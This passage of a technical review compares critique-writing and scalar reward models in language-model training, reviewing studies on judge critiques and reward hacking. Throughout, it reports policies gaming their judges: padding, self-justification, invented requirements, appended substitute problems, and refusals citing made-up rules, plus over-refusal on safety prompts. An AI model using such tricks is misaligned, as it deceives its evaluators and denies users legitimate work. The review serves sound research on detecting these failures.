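Critiques can be about style as easily as content. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a user who wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and a message about playing in advance to relieve stress. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the same response as the human expert. The expert had four reasons, and o3 found three of them, including that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini found none of the four and instead praised the emoji and the clear labels. It also gave the response credit for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't count them. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to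 add the heading whether or not it was true.

A scalar reward model might have made the same choice for equally poor reasons, but nobody would have seen them. The critique helps developers find the problem, but it doesn't make the judge check anything.

### Does the verdict follow from the critique?

A judge trained only on verdicts gets full reward for a correct verdict, however bad its critique. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so bad reasoning often leads to the right one. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer to a long calculation. If a judge reasons soundly on half of all pairs and guesses on the others, it gets 75% right, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. Training reinforces the reasoning that came before a lucky guess as strongly as the reasoning that found a real fault.

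Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the main arguments in each judge's critique with those in the human explanation. Among correct verdicts, the critique didn't match the explanation in 44% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the critiques may have named real faults that the annotators didn't mention.

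*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates with a different checker. Two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 gave wrong reasons for 33% and 51% of their correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The rate was 59% for RRM-32B, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, and 40% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B, although the two were almost equally accurate (74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B). When these two judges were used as reward models, the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and got worse with RRM-32B.

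Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons in this study and also checked the other models against them. Its error rate of 5.6% was the lowest of any model, but this may reflect agreement with itself more than sound judgment. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references from human reviews. For the other two benchmarks, it saw which answer had won and then explained why, so those references are justifications written after the fact.

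Wang, Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate reasons, and another model counted how many of them appeared in the judge's list. Each reason from the judge could match only one human reason, so a vague remark couldn't count more than once. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Both teams then compared judges trained on verdicts alone with judges that also had to give good reasons.

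| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 8 billion parameters (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 14 billion parameters (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

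Training on verdicts made the reasons worse in three of the four rows and barely changed them in the fourth. Rewarding good reasons helped in every row, but much less in creative writing, where the judge had seen no human explanations during training.

Before verdict-only training, 18% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Afterwards, 62% did. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. They call this "deceptive alignment", a term safety researchers usually reserve for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Nothing in the experiment suggests that kind of intent. The judge stopped checking answers carefully because superficial remarks earned the same reward.

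The critique can still influence the verdict. CLoud's scores became less accurate when its scoring layer had learned from another model's critiques, which would be surprising if the layer ignored the critiques. But the verdict can also contradict the critique, as began to happen when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons. A more direct test would replace a judge's critique with one that argues for the other answer and see whether the verdict changes.

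### Rewarding the critique

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a judge must do well on both to earn a high reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead give 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a little more for a correct one whose critique matches the human explanation.

The human explanation matters because models are poor at recognising bad critiques without one. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed the critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a person's.

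This bonus is a proxy reward too, and the judge learned to exploit it. Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the judge's critique. The judge began making so many points that some were bound to match, and its training reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes points the human didn't make. In longer runs, the judge then began repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became extremely long, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. Finally, the researchers instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition first.

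Because human explanations are expensive, they also trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that had no human explanation. A fixed version of this model became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, so they had to keep retraining it alongside the judge. With these precautions, rewarding critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven test sets, by an average of 1.9 points.

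Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace the overall similarity score with a checklist. One model, trained on human critiques, reads the prompt and both answers and lists the points that a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as covered correctly, missing or wrong. If m points are correct, u missing and e wrong, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three of five points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Repeating a point no longer raises the score, because each point on the list counts once. However, a false criticism unrelated to the list doesn't lower the score, so the judge can still gain by including as many criticisms as it can. Li and colleagues report that their judge's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, which suggests that it wasn't doing this.

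Their judge built from a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one trained on verdicts alone. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70.3% and 67.4%. Li and colleagues also reran the two earlier methods on the smaller model, and neither did much better than verdict-only training. The method based on Wang, Liu and colleagues' work reached 65.9%, although it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while verdict-only training used all 60,000. The method based on Wang, Wang and colleagues' work used the full set and reached 66.3%. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but the small differences are still a reason to be cautious about the earlier gains.

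These methods reward the model for good critiques and good verdicts, but none ensures that the verdict depends on the critique. They also teach the model whatever reasons the annotators gave, including any preference for longer answers.

### Do judges cope better with unfamiliar answers?

Gao and colleagues mostly attributed the decline they saw under scalar reward models to answers unlike any in the training data. A judge might do better on such answers because it can apply general knowledge from pretraining. For example, it can detect a wrong date even if it has never compared two essays on the French Revolution. A scalar reward model usually starts from the same kind of pretrained model, so it has much the same knowledge, but unlike a judge, it can't use that knowledge in several steps.

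A judge's advantage should therefore be greatest on tasks that need several steps, and results from Long-form RewardBench support this. The benchmark contains 1,816 examples with answers from 200 to more than 30,000 tokens long. On its mathematical reasoning questions, most scalar models were right about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 90.2% of the time. Overall, however, a scalar model with only 3 billion parameters scored highest at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6%.

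Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models generalise better than generative ones trained on the same data. They built 30,000 preference pairs, sorted them into four groups by length and trained both kinds of model on each group. The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models did better after training on longer answers. This result is evidence against the idea that a judge's knowledge transfers automatically. But the experiment varied the length of the training answers, and a policy under training can produce answers that are unfamiliar in many other ways. The experiment also compared only two kinds of model, so it can't separate the effect of generating a verdict from the effect of reasoning before it.

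The benchmark may also overrate reward models that are biased toward long answers. On the non-reasoning questions, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled, the winning answers were on average 33% to 55% longer than the losing ones. The longer answers may have been better, as Huang and colleagues argue, but a reward model with a simple length bias would also have scored well.

A separate test controlled for this by inserting false statements or harmful phrases into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The other version of each answer had a harmless passage in the same place. GPT-4o missed more of the errors as the answers got longer, especially errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model was less affected by length, but was better at catching errors near the end. The test used only one model of each kind, so the difference may not come from the output format. Still, the results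 show that a capable judge may overlook a fault in a long answer, which matters because policies under training tend to write long answers.

### Can a policy find answers that draw a wrong critique?

A policy doesn't have to fool the judge every time. Suppose an honest answer earns a grade of 6. Adding an invented statistic raises the grade to 8 if the critique misses it and lowers it to 3 if the critique catches it. If the critique misses the invention with probability p, adding it pays when

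8p + 3(1 − p) > 6,

that is, when p is above 0.6. A judge that catches 90% of inventions on average sounds safe by this standard, but the policy needs only one kind of invention that the judge misses more than 60% of the time. A harsher penalty helps, but only up to a point. If a caught invention earned a grade of 0, it would still pay whenever p was above 0.75.

It may be harder to find such a weakness in a judge than in a scalar model, because the judge examines the answer's claims in writing. But the critique depends on the answer's text, which the policy controls, and that text can include claims about itself, such as the heading that o3-mini accepted. The judges that learned to pad and repeat their critiques found a weakness of this kind in the language model that evaluated them during training. That evaluator could compare each critique with a person's explanation, whereas a judge used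 to train a policy often has only the prompt and the answer.

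## Do language models trained with critique-writing reward models hack less than those trained with scalar ones?

At least three research teams have compared a policy trained with a scalar reward model to one trained with a reward model that produces text, and all three found less reward hacking in the second. But each team also changed how training turned judgements into rewards, which alone can delay or reduce hacking. In one of the studies, the text wasn't a critique.

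### Two ways to train a writer

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained language models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They started two of the models from Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained one with a scalar reward model and GRPO, and the other with a critique-writing reward model and a new algorithm.

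The critique model reads a request and two answers, writes grading criteria for the request, compares the answers in a critique, and scores each from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues also built this model from Qwen3-32B-Base. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only pairs for which Claude picked the labelled winner regardless of which answer came first. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for scoring the labelled winner higher. A lead of less than 2 points earned only part of the accuracy reward, so scoring the winner 7.5 and the loser 7.0 earned a quarter of it.

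This model compares answers instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, so the researchers designed bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO) to train a policy with it. The policy writes a group of answers to one request, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. The critique model compares every answer with the reference. Answers that score higher than the reference get +1, and the rest get −1. Training uses these values without rescaling. BRPO also discards lopsided groups, in which the reference was probably unusually good or bad. From groups of 16, it keeps those in which 4 to 12 answers scored higher than the reference.

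| Measure | Scalar model with GRPO | Critique model with BRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's average answer length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Length of appended self-justification | 417 | 58 |
| Policy's score on the in-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

Self-justification here means text after the piece that explains how well the piece meets the request. It made up 22% of the scalar-trained policy's output and 4% of the critique-trained policy's. Without it, the scalar-trained policy's writing averaged 1,455 in length and the critique-trained policy's averaged 1,234 (Jia and colleagues don't give the unit), so the scalar-trained policy's writing was still about 18% longer.

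Some of the scalar-trained policy's answers turned into gibberish early in training, yet it got the highest WritingBench score of any model Jia and colleagues listed, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 8.55. Jia and colleagues crossed the score out as probably inflated by reward hacking. WritingBench is a public benchmark that wasn't used in training, but the policy's reward hacking evidently worked on it too, so a developer who relied on the benchmark alone would have chosen this policy.

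### Did the critiques make the difference?

The critique model produced the better policy even though it was worse at picking the preferred answer from fixed pairs. This can happen if its mistakes are more random. Suppose a judge is right 57.5% of the time and its errors follow no pattern. The better answer then gets +1 in 57.5% of comparisons and −1 in the rest, an average of +0.15, and over thousands of comparisons the policy improves. A scalar model might be right more often on ordinary pairs but always favour self-justification, which would push the policy towards self-justification on every prompt. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that static accuracy is also an unreliable guide among judges that all produce text. But Jia and colleagues didn't measure which mistakes their two reward models made on the policies' own answers, so this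 explanation is untested.

The reward models also learned from different data. The scalar model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs from many kinds of task, and the critique model on about 10,000 writing pairs. To choose the writing pairs, the researchers scored 30,000 with a scalar model and kept those where the preferred response had a high score and a large lead. This filter may have helped the critique model by removing mislabelled pairs, but it may also have passed on any bias toward length in the scalar model used for scoring. The critique model's lower accuracy may partly reflect its smaller dataset and unfinished training. Jia and colleagues stopped early because the model was always right or always wrong on more than 95% of the examples, so it learned nothing from them.

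BRPO may itself slow reward hacking. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 contains a trick that raises its score far above the other 15, which all score about the same. GRPO rescales that answer's reward to about 3.9 and each of the others to about −0.3. BRPO gives the answer with the trick +1, the same as an answer that narrowly beat the reference. The policy can still learn the trick because it still earns a reward, but no single answer can change the policy as much.

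A scalar model could be used with BRPO just as easily, since its scores for two answers show which one it rates higher. Jia and colleagues didn't train a policy this way. If they had, and it still padded its answers, that would be stronger evidence that the critiques helped prevent padding.

Jia and colleagues' main evaluator is another weak point. Their in-house test scores answers to 211 user requests with a scalar reward model, which they trained on people's preferences between answers to these requests. Scalar models often give long answers higher scores, so it is reassuring that this one gave the higher score to the policy that wrote less. They report that its scores correlate strongly with human judgements, but they don't give the correlation.

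People compared only a second pair of policies, which started from a model already fine-tuned to reason and follow instructions. In 166 comparisons, the critique-trained policy won 28, tied 120 and lost 18. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven in the 46 untied comparisons would still occur about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't show that either is better. The critique-trained policy did beat the fine-tuned model that both started from, with 47 wins and 13 losses, which is very unlikely to be chance.

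The in-house evaluator's scores also differed less between these two policies (3.93 against 3.69) than between the two that started from the pretrained model. A pretrained model's early answers are probably unlike anything in a reward model's training data, which may have put the scalar model at an unusual disadvantage in that comparison. Most developers fine-tune before reinforcement learning, so these two policies are closer to normal practice.

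Sample answers from the second pair suggest that critique training reduced self-justification but did not eliminate it. When asked for a farewell card to a cat of fifteen years, the scalar-trained policy wrote four versions and a list of design notes, while the critique-trained policy wrote one poem and five numbered notes on why it worked. When asked to comfort a heartbroken friend through food metaphors, the scalar-trained policy added an analysis of its metaphors, while the critique-trained policy wrote only the message.

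### Training both reward models on the same preferences

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, came closer to testing a scalar model under BRPO's conditions. To train a companion chatbot to respond with empathy, they fine-tuned two reward models on the same preference pairs. One was WorldPM-72B, a scalar model. The other was a 32-billion-parameter judge that works out from the conversation what kind of support the user wants, reasons about whether the policy's answer provides it, and then chooses between that answer and a reference answer. The policy is rewarded only if the judge chooses its answer.

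The scalar model was more accurate than the judge on fixed pairs, at 98.0% against 93.3%. On pairs with answers from a model that hadn't supplied the training data, the figures were 78.3% and 69.0%. These gaps overstate the scalar model's advantage, because the judge got credit only if it was right with the answers in both orders, while a scalar model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect it.

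The policy trained with the scalar model lengthened its answers within a few steps until they hit the maximum length. This happened with both GRPO and its variant DAPO. The researchers traced the problem to their preference data, in which the winning answers were typically longer. The judge had learned from the same pairs, but the reward in its run rose steadily, without a sudden jump. Biased labels therefore don't always lead to the same hack, at least not as quickly.

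However, the policy trained with the judge also had a second reward model, which rewarded it for sounding like a person. People rarely send a friend the longest reply a program allows, so this reward may have discouraged padding. Training with the judge also used reference answers and all-or-nothing rewards, and the researchers tested the effect of both on the scalar model.

Hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the scalar model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer was better than a reference. Replacing that probability with a simple win or loss also delayed hacking. So part of the judge's apparent advantage came from how the reward was computed, which developers can change without adopting a critique model. Neither change stopped the hacking, so something else about the judge's run must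 have helped, either the judge itself or the second reward model.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't compare the quality of the two trained policies. Their evidence that the judge is robust is mostly that the reward it gives rises smoothly, but this could also happen if the policy were slowly exploiting the judge.

In the same project, policies hacked two other generative judges. The researchers first asked existing language models whether a person or a machine had written each answer, and used the verdicts as a reward. The reward kept rising while the policy produced increasingly strange text. They then trained their own judge, which reasoned before its verdict but read only the answer, so it could not tell whether the answer fitted the conversation. It was right on 90.8% of ordinary test cases and 90.6% of the difficult ones they had collected from earlier hacked outputs, but a policy trained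 with it learned to sound natural while ignoring logic. A version that also read the conversation was right on only 31.3% of the difficult cases, yet it was the only one they found usable for training.

### A reward model that rewrites the answer

Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, used a reward model that writes text but not critiques. It writes a better version of the answer. During training, it sees the rejected answer from a preference pair and learns to generate the chosen one. When it sees the chosen answer, it learns to reproduce it unchanged. Its loss is

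−log P(chosen | prompt, rejected) − log P(chosen | prompt, chosen).

Training turns the rewritten answer into a reward by comparing it with the policy's answer token by token. Each token in the policy's answer gets +1 until the two texts first differ. After that, a token gets 0 if it is what the reward model would have written next and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the policy summarises a conversation as "Anna will call Ben tomorrow because she is busy" and the reward model's version stops after "tomorrow". Counting words as tokens, the first five words get +1 each. If the reward model would have written none of the last four, they get −1 each, and the total is 1.

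Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary scalar reward model with two versions of their method. One version rewards each token separately, and the other adds up the token rewards into a single reward for the whole answer. The results for the larger policy follow.

| Measure | Before training | Scalar model | Rewriting model, one total | Rewriting model, reward per token |
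|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of dialogue summaries | 146.7 | 164.1 | 144.2 | 145.0 |
| Summaries: win rate against starting model | (baseline) | 54% | 78% | 81% |
| Usefulness on safety prompts | −2.65 | −12.23 | −8.22 | −4.03 |
| Safety: win rate against starting model | (baseline) | 60% | 64% | 81% |

The longer summary was preferred in 61% of the training pairs, and the policy trained with the scalar model wrote summaries 12% longer than before. With the rewriting model, summaries stayed about the same length. Zhou and colleagues credit the richer feedback that language provides, but their reward rule discourages length by itself. Once the answer differs from the reward model's rewrite, no later token can earn a positive reward, so adding text to the end can only lower the total reward or leave it unchanged. When the researchers removed the positive rewards, the 7-billion-parameter policy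 wrote nothing 86% of the time. Under this rule, a reward model that gave poor advice about content might still have kept the summaries short.

On safety prompts, the scalar-trained policy began refusing to answer, even when a safe and helpful answer was possible. Zhou and colleagues didn't count refusals, but they measured usefulness with a separate reward model, and the large drop in that score is consistent with frequent refusals.

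Generating text doesn't seem to have prevented the loss of usefulness on its own. For the smaller policy, usefulness fell from −3.45 to −9.57 with the scalar model and to −9.16 when the rewriting model gave a single total reward. It fell only to −4.14 when the rewriting model rewarded each token separately. Separate rewards can penalise a refusal where it begins without penalising the rest of the answer equally. A scalar model adapted to reward each token would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers didn't include one.

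As judged by GPT-4, policies trained with a reward per token beat the scalar-trained ones 76.9% of the time on average across three tasks and both sizes. GPT-4 had also labelled the preference pairs for the dialogue summaries, so the win rate on that task measures how well each method learned GPT-4's own preferences. The other two tasks used existing preference datasets, and the rewriting model did better there too.

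Zhou and colleagues also trained policies without reinforcement learning. Each reward model picked the best of eight answers to each prompt, and they fine-tuned the starting model on its picks. The policy trained on the rewriting model's picks won about 56% of comparisons on safety and between 67% and 80% on summarisation. Picking from only eight answers leaves little room to exploit either reward model's errors, so these results show that the rewriting model chose better answers but don't show that it was harder to hack.

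### Gentler tests and reported failures

Ankner and colleagues' best-of-16 test of CLoud isolates the effect of the critique better than any of these training runs. In that test, CLoud's picks won only slightly more often than the scalar model's. But choosing the best of 16 answers is weak selection, and CLoud's small advantage might grow, shrink or disappear under selection as strong as Gao and colleagues used.

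*SHE* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward model in training a policy to judge whether products match a shopper's search. On about 13,000 examples, the policy's macro F1, which weights every category of match equally, was 77.31 with a scalar reward model, 77.66 with a generative one, and 77.04 with ordinary GRPO. The 0.35-point gap between the two reward models is about the size of the sampling error. The comparison also covers only final performance, so it can't show whether either policy exploited its reward.

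Other teams have trained policies with generative rewards alone and still encountered reward hacking. *FAPO* (2025) calls it the main algorithmic challenge of using generative reward models in large-scale training. In that paper, rewarding a policy for the proportion of its reasoning steps that were correct helped at first, but hacking then stalled progress.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports more severe failures in mathematics, where researchers can check the final answers. One policy learned to append a different problem to its solution. The reward model judged that problem instead of the original and gave full marks, while the policy's test accuracy fell almost to zero. Other policies exploited the formula for combining step marks. A solution with one wrong step in four has 75% of its steps correct, but splitting the three correct steps into nineteen trivial ones raises the figure to 95%. When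 the researchers divided the reward by the number of steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

These cases show that a complete collapse can still happen when the reward model writes text, even in a subject where a judge could check the working. They don't show that generative rewards are worse than scalar ones, because they included no scalar reward model for comparison.

No existing comparison combines matched reward models, a single rule for computing rewards, and training past the peak in gold quality. The table shows what each comparison held fixed and what it varied.

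| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed | Evidence on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Starting policy and type of task | Training algorithm, pairwise or separate scoring, and reward-model data | Less padding and self-justification with critiques; no clear difference in human preference |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Preference pairs | Size of reward model, second reward model, reference answers and all-or-nothing rewards | No sudden jump in reward with the judge; final quality not compared |
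| Zhou and colleagues | Starting policy, preference pairs and PPO | Reward model's training objective, rule for computing rewards and, in one version, rewards per token | Shorter summaries and a smaller loss of usefulness with rewritten answers |
| Ankner and colleagues | Underlying language model, comparisons and best-of-16 selection | Extra training on a larger model's critiques | Not measured; slightly higher win rate with critiques |
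| *SHE* | Task and test data | Form of the reward model | Not measured; almost equal final scores |

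## Does reasoning before the verdict protect a judge during training?

Two 2026 studies compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges built from the same language models, and their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that training with answer-only judges led to reward hacking, while policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving. Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges usually trained better policies. Within each study, both kinds of judge supplied rewards in the same way, which avoids a problem that weakened the comparisons with scalar models. However, a difference between the gold evaluators the two studies used to measure quality may explain the conflict.

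### When the reasoning judges won

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold evaluator. It reasoned at length about each answer and then gave it a score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these judgements to train judges built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

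1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81.

If the gold score is 8, a judge receives a reward of 0.95 for giving a 6 and 0.56 for giving a 2. Liu and colleagues report that this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a broad mix of requests, for up to 1,200 steps. With answer-only judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the gold evaluator rose and then fell. This pattern appeared with judges of all four sizes, although larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the fall.

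With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores peaked higher than with the answer-only judge of the same size, but later declined.

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to find out what had caused the sudden rise. The policy consistently refused the user's request, cited a rule against it that didn't exist, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold evaluator gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions already required it to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Rewording the instructions to target this trick didn't help.

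The reasoning judge did not stop the policy from finding a trick that also worked on the gold evaluator. Someone who asked for an essay got a refusal, but both scores rose together, so this would not count as reward hacking if the gold evaluator's score defined quality.

It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both much more capable models. On its 500 hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, the policy scored 39.1%.

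Liu and colleagues also tested judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This training took about six times as long, so they used only one size of judge and one starting policy. The policy trained with the answer-only judge again hacked its reward, while the one trained with the reasoning judge kept improving under the gold evaluator. The latter scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, almost level with o3. Its tricks included inventing user requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as real.

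For the hard prompts, Arena-Hard instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer, compare both answers with its own, and explain its assessment before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1 still usually chose the deceptive answers, so reasoning before the verdict was not enough to protect it.

Some of the improvement with reasoning judges may have been real. The refusal that Liu and colleagues quote comes from step 1,100, after the slow early rise had ended. If the earlier answers were honest attempts, a developer who stopped at step 700 might have had a useful policy. Checking this would take human ratings of answers from several stages of training.

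### Which part of the reasoning judge mattered?

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the reasoning judges different. They measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator using Krippendorff's alpha, shown here on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
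| Answer-only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same size, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, distilled | 85.9 | Gold score kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled (982 tokens of reasoning) | 89.3 | Gold score kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Weaker policies on average |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled (43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
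| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote out reasoning before their scores, but they had not been trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning. Policies trained with them hacked their rewards much as they did with answer-only judges. At 4 billion parameters, skipping distillation lowered agreement only from 85.9 to 85.1, so a developer testing both judges on fixed answers would have had little reason to prefer either. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no training as a judge soon gave the policies trained with it higher scores, but they improved very little under the gold evaluator.

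The gold evaluator wrote a rubric for each request, and the answer-only judge read it before scoring. This tested whether the evaluator's knowledge could be passed on in another form. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they helped a trained judge much less and didn't prevent hacking. The answer-only judge still gave a single overall score without writing out any reasoning, unlike the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, which explained their decision on every criterion.

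Longer reasoning seems to have helped. To train the judges that reasoned less, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b reason at lower effort and kept only the examples on which it gave the same score as at high effort. But the gold evaluator that scored the policies always reasoned at high effort, so the judge that reasoned longest, writing 982 tokens, also resembled it most closely. These experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of longer reasoning from that of resembling the gold evaluator.

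### When the answer-only judges won

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing, using pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt. They counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning, and used it as their gold evaluator. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

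The researchers then used the gold evaluator's verdicts as labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdicts directly. The reasoning judges wrote their own reasoning and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them when their verdict matched the label. The researchers also added a bonus for judging a pair of stories correctly in both orders. It had almost no effect because it doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO's rescaling turns rewards of 0 and 2 into the same values as 0 and 1.

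At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only ones on fixed pairs of stories. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO for about 460 steps. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. They discarded pairs when the judge's two verdicts cancelled out.

The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A policy rated D points above another should win a comparison with probability

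1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. The table shows how much higher the policy's peak rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
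| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge won in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Each curve comes from a single run, so the intervals cover only the chance variation in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results would change if the researchers trained the policies again.

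Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end compared with 60 for the other policies. In a separate set of comparisons between trained and untrained judges, the proxy and gold scores of a 4-billion-parameter policy clearly moved apart. Its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The drop in gold rating means the gold evaluator would choose a story from the earlier policy about 85% of the time. The final gold rating is noisy, however, since it had been 577 only ten steps earlier.

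With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results are compatible if larger policies move away from their starting point in fewer steps, but a developer who replaces a small policy with a larger one may need to stop training sooner.

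Larger judges usually trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among answer-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest peak with the 14-billion-parameter judge. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

The gold evaluator preferred the answer-only policies, but this is weaker evidence of good writing than the ratings suggest. When both the policy and the answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A reader of several stories would soon notice this, but a judge that sees two stories for one prompt can't.

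Raychev and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks. It chose the answer-only policy's story 42 times, which they call inconclusive. It chose that story in 17 of the 40 pairs from policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges, and in 25 of the 40 from policies trained with 14-billion-parameter judges. If it had shared the gold evaluator's preferences, it would have chosen that story about 60 times out of 80, based on the Elo gaps. The audit therefore can't show which policies wrote better, but it suggests that the large lead depended on the gold evaluator. Qwen3-235B was not a very independent check, because it also judged without reasoning and belongs to the same family of models.

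### Why might the two studies disagree?

The studies differed in several ways at once.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning | Qwen3-32B, verdict only |
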